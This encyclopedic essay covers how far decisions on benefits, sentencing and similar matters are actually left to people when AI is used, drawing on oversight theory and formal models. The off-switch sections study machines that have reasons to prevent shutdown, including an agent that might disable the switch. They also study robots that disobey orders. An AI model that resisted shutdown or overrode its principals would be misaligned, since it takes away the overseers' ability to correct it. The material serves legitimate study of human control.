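# Keeping consequential decisions in human hands when working with AI

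## The principle and where it comes from

In AI ethics and governance, keeping consequential decisions in human hands is the principle that people should use AI systems as collaborators and advisers but should not let them decide matters that seriously affect someone's life, such as a prison term, a diagnosis or the loss of an income. Legislators, armed forces and AI companies have all written versions of it. Most versions assume that an observer can tell whether a person or a machine made a decision, which is often hard in practice.

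Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a report series on digital rights, a staff member conducted an interview on a computer, the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the result determined the applicant's profile. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 predetermined answers, and that 2% of the unemployed were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile were less likely to get help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's plan to scrap the system, notes that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

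The clerk who dealt with a single mother in the third profile asked the questions and entered the answers, but had not chosen the scores that meant she would get little help. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a category afterwards. The software calculated the total using weights fixed long before she walked in. So the designers of the scoring probably decided for whole classes of applicants at once, and the clerk, the only person she met, decided almost nothing. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. When the Human Rights Commissioner referred the matter to the Constitutional Court, the main objection was instead that parliament should have set out in statute which data the tool could use.

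Similar arrangements are still appearing. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that selects benefit claims for review. The department said that staff will make all the decisions.

### Cooperation instead of ceding

*Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2020) states the principle compactly. This white paper of a few pages was written for the Computing Community Consortium, a body that speaks for US computing researchers. It expects people to become ever more willing to cede decisions to machines, and proposes finding ways to work cooperatively with AI "rather than just giving machines the power to make decisions that affect us". The word "just" leaves room for handing some decisions over, and the paper doesn't list which ones people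 should keep. It is a research agenda and treats control mostly as a set of open questions.

Cooperation has several meanings. In early research on distributed AI, the cooperating programs shared a single utility function, a numerical measure of what they were all trying to achieve. Economists start with agents who want different things, so cooperation has to come from self-interest. Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can serve each player's interest, because a player who is betrayed can retaliate in later rounds.

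Bertino and colleagues called for AI systems that understand human preferences, model how others behave, respond to norms and operate within existing law. Even understanding preferences is difficult. Someone who eats a candy bar today but thinks they should go to the gym tomorrow has a revealed preference for the candy and a latent preference for exercise. A system that learns only by watching will pick up the revealed preference and base its decisions for that person on it. That is a reason to keep asking people what they want, however capable the system is.

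The paper predicts only that many partnerships between people and AI will be asymmetric, "with the human ultimately in control". In the same sentence, it acknowledges that people already cannot fully understand what these systems do just by watching them.

The principle stems from a worry that once people cede some decisions to AI, they will stop paying attention and so cede more. Bertino and colleagues asked which decisions would be left at the end, and how the systems would keep up with a society's changing views of right and wrong, since even detecting such a change requires feedback from users. They offered no data, and the sequence is not inevitable. A driver can let software choose the route and still choose the destination. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, also lists the delegation of key decisions as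 a risk that could cause people to lose both control and mental sharpness.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a present-day version with a different cause. AI companies are handing their own research to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps by taking actions themselves. Once agents do most of a process, the remaining human steps slow it down. Suppose a project takes ten hours, and agents can reduce nine of them to almost nothing. Cutting half an hour of human review before the agents take over saves 5% of the time, while cutting it afterward roughly doubles the speed. Competition is therefore enough to push companies to cut human review, even if everyone is still paying attention.

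At the AI company Anthropic, agents "led" 26% of research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. An agent leads work when it completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve. According to public information, people still set the higher-level direction and authorise the decisions with the largest consequences. The figures therefore support the first part of the sequence. The claim that authority over decisions will soon follow is still a forecast by Apollo Research, a research group that wants governments to require disclosure.

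### Forerunners

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had most of these concerns by the middle of the twentieth century. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he wrote of decision-making machines, "Woe to us if we let it decide our conduct", unless we have examined the laws of the machine's action and know that it will act on principles we accept. He thought we could have no such assurance with a machine that learns, because it need not decide as its owners would have. He extended the warning to organisations. He considered an army or a government bureau that uses people as cogs to be a machine too, even though its parts are flesh and blood.

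Ten years later, Wiener (1960) added an argument about speed in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that people can in theory criticise a machine, but the criticism may come long after it could have made a difference. Stopping a machine requires both a working switch and knowing when to use it. He compared an operator who lacks that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because they get no signals about where their limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

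In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener suspected that some people want the machine to decide so that they can place responsibility for a dangerous decision on a device "which has a presumed objectivity". He admitted that this is hard to establish in any particular case. He also proposed that a translation machine should offer many versions of a sentence and leave the choice to a human critic. Similarly, a diagnostic machine may pick out elements for the doctor to use but need not complete the diagnosis without the doctor. He predicted that a closed medical system would sooner or later cause many deaths.

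The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was more hopeful. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) gave people the work of setting goals, forming hypotheses, choosing criteria and judging results, and gave computers the routine work that prepares for a decision. Licklider had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for example by finding data, converting units and plotting graphs. One man's observation of himself is weak evidence, but the proposal was plausible enough. He distinguished it from "humanly extended machines", systems whose designers had aimed at full automation and left people only the jobs that proved infeasible to automate. He also foresaw the continuing difficulty of neatly separating the contributions of a person and a computer when both find relevant precedents and the computer then suggests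 the course the person already favoured.

Licklider based his case on results, arguing that a partnership between a person and a machine would outperform a person working alone. He expected this arrangement to be temporary, lasting perhaps 10, 15 or 500 years, and conceded that machines might one day dominate thinking altogether. A theorem-proving program of his day worked at the pace of Brooklyn high school students. In 2026, as Pistillo and colleagues recount, OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours and resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Anyone who now argues for keeping decisions with people on the grounds that people and machines decide better together has to show this case by case. Wiener's argument from responsibility does not weaken in the same way when machines improve.

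The best-known recent wording comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that grew out of a conference and has gathered 5,720 signatures. Principle 16 reads, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and gives the purpose of delegating as accomplishing objectives that humans have chosen. It does not rule out delegating any particular decision, whereas the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had urged in the 1970s that some decisions never be handed over. A state that openly chose to let software sentence offenders would comply with principle 16. Principle 8 would add only that the system must provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit.

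It is not obvious how anyone could break the principle. Conn (2017) asked several researchers about its wording in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, and the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene pointed out that people build AI systems and so, in some sense, delegate everything the systems do. He took the principle as a demand for awareness, meaning that people should have chosen to let machines make whatever decisions they make. Greene thought this would become much harder with flexible systems, and asked, "How do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" His example was an employer who tells someone to solve a problem without adding that they must not murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it.

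The Asilomar wording also does little to prevent the sequence that troubled Bertino and colleagues. Someone who chooses each time to hand over a decision never violates principle 16 but may end up with very little left to decide. John Havens, who then ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is one where people hear that the system works 99% of the time and they can just sit there.

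### What the principle allows

The principle allows AI to give advice. Bertino and colleagues went well beyond advice. They wanted systems that intervene when helpful, and asked which human decisions could benefit from "AI supervision". *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) acknowledges, while listing risks, that AI advice can widen access to expertise, improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even when they kept the final approval. Anyone who wants to keep a decision in human hands therefore has to consider how and when the advice reaches the person deciding.

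A person also does not have to perform every step. Greene's example was a walking robot, whose operator does not choose every joint angle and is content to let the robot place its feet as long as it obeys higher-level commands. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies this idea on a scale: full autonomy for low-risk routine work such as data input, mandatory human supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and a purely supporting role for AI in surgery or weapons. The scale depends on how well tasks are sorted. Content moderation is in the middle tier, though losing an account can be very serious for someone who earns a living online. Users also seem to distinguish between doing the work and holding authority over it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants made separate judgments about how much work an AI should do and where authority over consequential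 decisions should remain.

### Basic terms

A *consequential decision* has a legal, financial, medical, physical or similarly serious effect on a person, or is hard to reverse. Refusing someone a disability benefit is one example. Pistillo and colleagues apply the same test inside AI companies to approvals that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong, such as approving a model's release or weaker oversight of agents. They want companies to publish a list of decisions they will never delegate.

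*Delegation* means giving a machine the power to settle a matter, in name or in practice. A bank delegates in name if it lets software refuse loans, and in practice if its clerks confirm every refusal without reading it. A *decision aid* scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides, like a program that flags suspicious X-rays for a radiologist. The British benefits model would also count as a decision aid, although if its selections stand, it settles who has to go through a review.

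In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A minister who signs 200 licences a day has formal authority over them, but the civil servant who draws up the list has most of the real authority.

In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. She succeeds with probability E, which depends on her effort, and he succeeds with probability e. If she knows, she picks her own favourite. If only he knows, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

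E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

where B is what her favourite project is worth to her and α is the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from his. The second term is the rubber stamp. Now put software in the subordinate's place, let it always have a proposal (e = 1), and give an official time to look properly into one file in ten (E = 0.1). The software then has real authority over 90% of the files. If α is 0.8, the office still gets 82% of the value that full knowledge would bring, and the official has behaved sensibly throughout. Overload and urgency make matters worse by lowering E. Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind, with careers and interests of their own. For software, α would measure how closely its objective matches the purpose of the office, and the official may have no idea what that number is.

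*Rubber-stamping* is approving a machine's output without forming your own judgement, as when a doctor accepts a suggested diagnosis before opening the file. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An example is a nurse who gives the dose on the screen despite an allergy warning on the patient's chart. A less obvious case is a pilot who misses a fault because no alarm sounded. Rubber-stamping and automation bias can look identical from outside, but a person with automation bias may have tried hard to judge.

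The *override rate* is the share of machine recommendations that the human decider changes or rejects. If caseworkers change 6 recommendations in 100, the rate is 6%. A low rate could come from excellent recommendations or from inattentive staff. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers override, much as US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers catch flaws, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

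## What counts as delegating a decision

An office can calculate an override rate only after its system has been running for a while, but the design of the process shows earlier who is likely to decide. Engineers have long ranked designs by how much they leave to the machine. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers every option, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards, while at level 10 it leaves people out altogether.

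The scale applies separately to four parts of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An office can heavily automate the first two and leave the choice to its staff. This is less cautious than it sounds, because staff receive any errors in the gathered information as facts.

Suppose a woman claims housing benefit, and the software finds more money in her bank account than the rules allow. Most of it belongs to her brother, who is about to buy a flat and has parked his deposit with her. A letter in her file explains this, but the software reads only the balance, so it proposes a refusal. The benefit office could have set up its process in five ways:

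1. Advice on request: an officer decides from the file and can ask the software for its result.
2. Standing recommendation: the software's result appears at the top of every file, and the officer enters a decision (level 4).
3. Approval: the software drafts the refusal, which goes out when the officer clicks "approve" (level 5).
4. Timed veto: the refusal goes out after 24 hours unless the officer stops it (level 6).
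5. Full automation: the refusal goes out at once, and a manager sees monthly totals (level 7 or higher).

An officer handles the claim in every arrangement except full automation, so an office using any of the other four could truthfully say that a human is involved.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the ten-level scale does not mark a break between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, nothing happens until a person approves the decision, whereas at level 6 the decision takes effect unless the person vetoes it in time.

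They use this difference to define two terms that researchers and lawyers often mix up. A person is *in the loop* of a decision process if no run of the process can produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. Someone whose signature is required for a decision to take effect is therefore in the loop, however routine the signing has become. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. A person is *on the loop* if every default run produces a decision, but the person could step in to prevent, change or override it.

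The two designs differ most clearly when the officer is off sick. In the approval design, proposed refusals pile up until someone approves them. The wait can harm the woman if her rent is due, but nobody has refused her. In the timed veto design, she is refused the next day because nobody was there to veto it.

When the officer is at her desk but overloaded, requiring her approval can have the same effect as a timed veto. If she checks the few files she has time for and clicks "approve" on the rest, the same letters go out under both designs, and the software has real authority over the unread files. Requiring approval protects the claimant only if unread files stay unapproved.

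Which definition applies also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver must confirm each lane change but can merely override the route, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The Polish clerk who typed in answers at the job centre was also in the loop, since the software could not produce a profile without her. That classification is correct because the definition is meant to describe a person's position in the process, but one can infer little about a person's influence from knowing that they are in the loop.

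*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a stricter test. It models the machine as a program that can pause and query a person, and calls a query *real* only if the person's answer could lead to at least two different outputs. Stopping the program does not count as an output. If no query is real, the person is doing *trivial monitoring*. One real query at the end makes an *endpoint action*, and several, with no limit fixed in advance, make an *involved interaction*. In the paper's example, a driver who can only take or ignore the one route on offer is a trivial monitor, while a driver who picks between the fastest and the most fuel-efficient route performs an endpoint action. Someone who types "I want to visit my sibling" and answers questions about dates and luggage has an involved interaction, which may end with a suggestion to take the train.

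By this test, the classification of the approval design depends on which buttons the officer has. If her screen has only "approve" and "stop", Baum and Laux would class her as a gate, but Chiodo and colleagues would class her as a trivial monitor. A third button, "grant instead", makes the query real. That button matters a great deal to the claimant, because "stop" leaves her with no decision and no money. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives people room to catch problems early. They also argue that in every arrangement, making the system easier for people to interpret makes it harder to say who is responsible.

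### When the correction comes

Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which someone on the loop can correct a system. *Synchronous* correction happens before a decision takes effect, as with the veto. A Friday review is still synchronous if the office holds all refusals until then, even if the delay is long. *Asynchronous* correction happens after decisions take effect. For example, a reviewer might read last month's refusals, notice that bank balances can mislead, and have the software changed. This helps later claimants, but the woman whose balance included her brother's deposit has already received her refusal letter.

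*Anticipatory* correction happens in advance. For example, the office might forbid the software to refuse anyone because of their savings when the file contains a letter about the account. Baum and Laux count such a limit as correction rather than ordinary design only if someone sets it for this particular use while the system is in service and can revise it later. They think such limits may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow. Emergency braking in a car is a simpler case, where nobody can react in time to correct it but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. But a limit covers only what its author foresaw, so an office that has never thought about deposits held for relatives will not write the rule about letters.

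### Whose judgement it is

Two officers in the same position can reach their judgements in different ways. Baum and Laux call a person's judgement *complementary* if the person could in principle have reached it independently of the system, and *hybrid* if it could not have had the same content without the system. Their example of complementary judgement is a judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning. A surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour through an augmented-reality overlay makes a hybrid judgement.

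This distinction is separate from the one between gates and switches. A warehouse operator who watches robots on a dashboard and steps in on her own assessment is on the loop, and her judgement complements the system's. A clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care is also on the loop, but years of use may have changed how she recognises a patient in danger, and the change persists even when she overrides the system. Baum and Laux consider her position precarious because effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system.

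The standing recommendation could do the same to the benefit officer. After five years of files that open with a red or green mark, a high balance may look like a refusal to her. It is hard to say whether her judgement is still complementary. In principle she could ring the bank or the brother, but if she has three minutes for each file she will not. Workload therefore matters as much as the design of the screen, and the words "in principle" in the test tend to obscure this. Baum and Laux accept that the distinction is a matter of degree and leave measuring it to empirical research.

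Baum and Laux are firmer about the officer who clicks "approve" on everything. They define a *human overseer* as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. An officer whose click lets refusals go through is part of the process, but she doesn't oversee it unless she also has the preparation and the means to interrupt it. A well-prepared person on the loop can therefore protect a claimant better than an inattentive person in the loop. Baum and Laux read the EU's AI Act as requiring the well-prepared person. They read the EU's data protection law as requiring, on its wording, only a person in the loop, even an inattentive one.

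One person can hold both roles, and in small offices often has to. The officer who processes the refusals then also has to catch the software's errors. She knows the files well but is less detached from them. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer who looks at patterns across many cases, or a display of the cases where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark, but neither removes the conflict between her two roles.

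### What makes the position count

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) used the term *quasi-automation* for including people as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated process. He listed seven things to check: how much time the person has, how qualified they are, how much liability they carry, how much support they get, how far they must adapt to the system, whether they have all the relevant information, and whether they have the authority to change the outcome and regularly use it.

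Time is the easiest factor to measure. Wagner cited an estimate by the EU's border agency that a guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. He also cited research on automated cars, in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver with five seconds to prevent a crash is present and liable, but cannot do much. Wagner later told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, that some human checks last three to five seconds and exist to evade legal rules. That motive is harder to prove than the length of the checks.

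Wagner lists liability as a warning sign. The more blame a person would carry for a failure, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there to take the blame. Wagner describes organisations using a person to avoid responsibility, which Wiener had suspected people of doing with machines.

Regular disagreement is the weakest item on Wagner's list, since a low override rate may only mean that the software is good. Wagner also gives no thresholds. His list can give reason to suspect quasi-automation, but it can seldom settle the question.

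Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) went further in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and hold that a person oversees effectively if, and only if, they meet four conditions. Applied to the benefit officer, the conditions come out as follows:

- *Causal power*: she can actually change the result. A stop button that does not work is what they call a pseudo-option.
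- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the case and about her options. She needs to see the brother's letter and to know that the software ignored it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or a numbingly dull job can prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to prevent wrongful refusals while giving other interests their due. A target for closed files can pull her the other way.

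Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, an officer who never had access to the letter is not morally responsible for the refusal she signed, whatever her job description says. They concede that all four conditions come in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They say this vagueness is intentional, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control, but it is still a problem for an inspector.

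Their account also explains how an office can take away real authority without changing anyone's rights. If the officer must file a report when she overrides the software but not when she agrees with it, she may let doubtful refusals stand because she fears her reasons will look weak. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, applied the four conditions to the design of such jobs. It concluded that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions, but that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

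### Control without anyone at the desk

Wagner and Sterz et al. focus on the person working alongside the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask whether any human controls the system. On their account, someone can control a system without being present when it acts. The term "meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons and, according to *Human-controllable AI*, still has no universally accepted definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based theirs on a theory of free will in which people are responsible for actions that come from their own decision mechanism, provided it responds to reasons. They derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this theory.

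The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts they depend on, so that it would behave differently if those facts were different. One image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefit software fails in the same way. Savings limits exist because people with money of their own can pay their own rent, but the software responds to the balance and would refuse the woman whether or not the money was hers.

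The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. An office of conscientious people can fail this condition if nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Suppose the programmers know that the software ignores letters but think only the officers are responsible for refusals, while the officers accept that responsibility but believe the software reads letters.

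Full automation can satisfy the two conditions, for example if the head of the office knows the software's limits, confines it to claims with no dispute about savings, and answers for the results. The approval design can fail both even when an officer approves the claims, which is a problem for a simple rule requiring a human signature.

The account also has an uncomfortable consequence, which its authors accept: control in this sense is compatible with bad aims, because the account does not fix whose reasons the system must track. A minister who knows that the software wrongly refuses people, and keeps it because it saves money, may well be in meaningful control of it. The woman could reasonably complain of injustice, but it would be misleading to say that a machine decided her claim, since the minister decided it and thousands of others without reading the files.

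Real authority "of the software" is therefore shorthand. It belongs to whoever chose the rules and understands what they do, and if nobody understands them, no person has it. With that in mind, authority over the housing claim falls out like this:

| Design | Formal authority | Real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The officer | The officer, if she reads the file before she asks |
| Standing recommendation | The officer | The officer on files she examines, the software on the rest |
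| Approval | The officer | The software on every file she clicks through; with no "grant" button, she can block a refusal but not award the benefit |
| Timed veto | The office, with a right of veto for the officer | The software, except where she steps in before the deadline |
| Full automation | The office, in whose name the letter goes out | The software, within whatever limits the office has set |

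People keep formal authority in every row. But the office with full automation has delegated the decision to refuse, and an office that uses approval or a standing recommendation may in practice have delegated most of its refusals, depending on how many files its officers have time to read.

### Decisions that should stay with a person

Whether an office has delegated a decision is a separate question from whether it should have. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *Non-Delegable Core* of government decisions that no algorithmic system may legitimately take, however capable it becomes. A decision belongs to the core if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs contextual moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. For these decisions, a human must be "constitutively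 present in the act of deciding", so supervision from a distance and later review are not enough. In Baum and Laux's terms, the core needs a human gate who can really contest what the software proposes.

Engin and colleagues argue that public authority is legitimate only if it leads back to someone whom others can sanction, remove or overrule. Software cannot bear responsibility, so a chain of authority that ends in software leads back to no one who can. This argument does not depend on how well machines judge, whereas Weizenbaum reserved some decisions for people because computers lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues argue that better software makes the problem worse, because people find it harder to second-guess and are more tempted to defer to it.

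One of the three objections Engin and colleagues answer is that decisions made under rules are human decisions because people wrote the rules. They reply that core decisions are exactly those that rules cannot settle in advance. This reply works for the criterion of moral judgement, but not obviously for the other three criteria. For example, a state pension may well be a matter of fundamental rights, but refusing one to a 50-year-old only requires checking their date of birth against a rule.

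Another objection is that a second AI system could check the first. They reply that adding a second system lengthens the chain without ending it in a person, which follows if one accepts their premise about responsibility.

The paper treats as strongest the objection that a good automated system can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. It grants all of this, but replies that improving what the system does doesn't supply anyone to answer for it. That reply won't satisfy someone who cares mostly about correct decisions, and it might not satisfy a claimant who has to choose between an accountable officer and an accurate program. The argument also has an internal difficulty. The paper says that the settled arrangement of the industrial era was a minister who answered for every decision made under her authority, but she cannot have been present at more than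 a handful of them. If she could answer for officials she never met, the paper needs a stronger reason why she could not answer for software she had approved.

The criteria are easy to apply to some decisions. Refusing bail meets all four because it takes away a person's liberty by force, for weeks that nobody can give back, and calls for judgement about the individual. A speeding fine is coercive but small, and the state can refund it. If a single criterion is enough, as the wording suggests, a person would have to decide every speeding fine.

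In child protection, much depends on which step one examines. Removing a child from a family is plainly a core case. Engin and colleagues also name referrals, an earlier step, but it is less clear whether they would include software that only ranks incoming calls by urgency. A family ranked last may never get a visit, even though nobody has made a decision about it.

The housing claim is harder still, because whether a refusal is reversible, and so whether it belongs to the core on this criterion, depends on how fast the appeals body works. The office can pay the arrears after an appeal, but if the appeal takes six months and the landlord evicts after two, the tenant has already lost her home. The criteria also don't distinguish between granting and refusing, although a mistaken grant costs some public money and a mistaken refusal can leave a tenant without a home. An office could reasonably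 automate the grants and leave the refusals to its officers.

The core covers only governing decisions, so it may exclude a bank's refusal of a loan, even though that can hurt as much as a refusal of benefits. Engin and colleagues extend the core to private companies that exercise governing functions, and they mention access to credit when they describe the power of large technology firms, but they do not say whether an ordinary lender counts. They also do not give their own account of which rights are fundamental, and they leave the exact boundary in criminal justice, immigration, welfare and child protection to later work. For now, the criteria are more useful for identifying decisions that need scrutiny than for settling whether those decisions belong in the core.

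They added a second level because of content moderation. Removing a single post rarely meets any of the four criteria, but millions of removals can narrow what the public can find and discuss. They ask for an institution with the power to correct such patterns to monitor them continuously, but do not require a person in each decision. The benefit office would need this monitoring too. Refusing one tenant who was holding her brother's deposit looks like an ordinary mistake. If a few hundred people were refused while holding money for relatives, the pattern would become visible only if somebody sorted the refusals by reason and read the letters.

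## Formal models of when a machine should leave the decision to a person

Whether sorting refusals and reading letters is worth the staff time depends on how often the software and the officer are each wrong, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Computer scientists and economists have built small mathematical models of this trade-off. The models compare arrangements by their results alone, so they don't cover who can be held accountable for a decision.

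### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that removes this reason. Their machine tries to get the best result for a person but is unsure what that person wants.

Suppose an AI agent manages a woman's bank account and proposes to cancel a payment that looks like a duplicate. Let U be what the cancellation is worth to her. If the payment really is a duplicate, U is +10. If it is the rent on her mother's flat, U is −20. She knows which it is, while the agent can only put the probability of a duplicate at 0.8. It has three options:

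- Act: cancel the payment at once, which yields U.
- Stop: drop the proposal, which yields 0.
- Defer: show her the proposal and let her allow or block it.

E[...] denotes an average weighted by probabilities. Acting is worth E[U] = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Stopping is worth 0, so the best the agent can do alone is max(E[U], 0) = 4. A perfectly rational account holder allows the cancellation only when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)] = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

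Deferring to such a person is never worse than deciding without her, whatever the probabilities, because she allows every gain and blocks every loss. It is strictly better whenever both a gain and a loss are possible. The difference, here 4, is the value of her knowledge. If the agent were already certain about the payment, asking would add nothing. Asking would also be useless if her answer were unrelated to U. If she decided by tossing a coin, for example, deferring would be worth only 2.

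### Errors and the price of a review

If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the payment is a duplicate or the rent, deferring is worth 8(1 − p) − 4p = 8 − 12p, which is better than acting only if p is below one third. If each review also takes time and trouble worth c, deferring is better only when p is below (4 − c)/12. That limit is one quarter when c = 1 and one sixth when c = 2, and when c = 4, deferring to even a perfect reviewer is no better than acting.

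A single error rate combines two kinds of mistake that affect the value of deferring differently. Let f be the share of good proposals she blocks and s the share of harmful ones she lets through. Deferring is then worth 8 − 8f − 4s − c. If she approves everything, f = 0 and s = 1, so deferring is worth 4 − c. This is c less than the agent would have achieved alone, because her review subtracts c without blocking anything harmful.

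People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this with a person who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. At β = 10, our account holder blocks 27% of the good cancellations and allows 12% of the harmful ones, so deferring is worth about 5.4. At β = 20, she blocks 38% of the good ones and allows 27% of the harmful ones, so deferring is worth about 3.9, slightly less than acting.

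For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived a general expression:

gain from deferring = σ² · S − |μ| · C

S is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with U. C is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term makes asking more valuable when the machine is unsure and the person's answer depends on what is good for her. The second is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random. The paper's example of a negative gain is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and whether the toddler pressed a stop button would have little to do with danger. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and found that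 the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine very unsure of itself lowers what it can achieve, and lowers it more when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledged a limitation of the game: the machine can get information only from the person's answer. An agent that could look up the landlord's name might calculate that it would do better to disable the switch, check the name and then decide.

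Even a small penalty for asking can change whether a machine defers to a person. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the machine learn a person's tastes from her comparisons, such as which of two risottos she prefers. They proved that when communication is penalised, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a machine that kept only its best estimate of her tastes never deferred, while machines that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was sometimes did. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the machine for asking.

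*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out a rule for an agent that lacks one requirement of its task and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask. While the agent waits for an answer, another search is worthwhile if it costs less than

q(k) · (η + w/a)

where q(k) is the chance that a search succeeds after k failures, η is the cost of the person's answer, 1/a is the expected wait in periods and w is the cost of each period. In one worked case the waiting agent gives up searching after five failures. The rule suits missing facts. It would be a poor guide to whether someone should lose a benefit, because there the officer's judgement may be the thing that is missing, and no search will turn it up.

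### Obedience and wrong models

In the off-switch game the person only approves or blocks. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, let her give orders, which the robot may disobey. The robot treats each order as evidence of what she wants and picks the action that best fits all the evidence so far. Its *autonomy advantage* is

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(her order)]

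where R is the reward to her. If she never errs, Δ is zero and the best robot simply obeys. If she sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model of her can always do better by occasionally disobeying, so blind obedience has a price. The price is eventually higher for more erratic people, though their orders are also weaker evidence and the robot takes longer to learn from them.

All this assumes that the robot's model covers everything she cares about. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person. When they removed some of those features from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed too often, and Δ could turn negative. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage and made the robot more obedient. The housing software from the previous section also lacks a relevant feature, whose money is in the account, so an officer's order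 to pay the woman who was holding her brother's deposit would look like a mistake.

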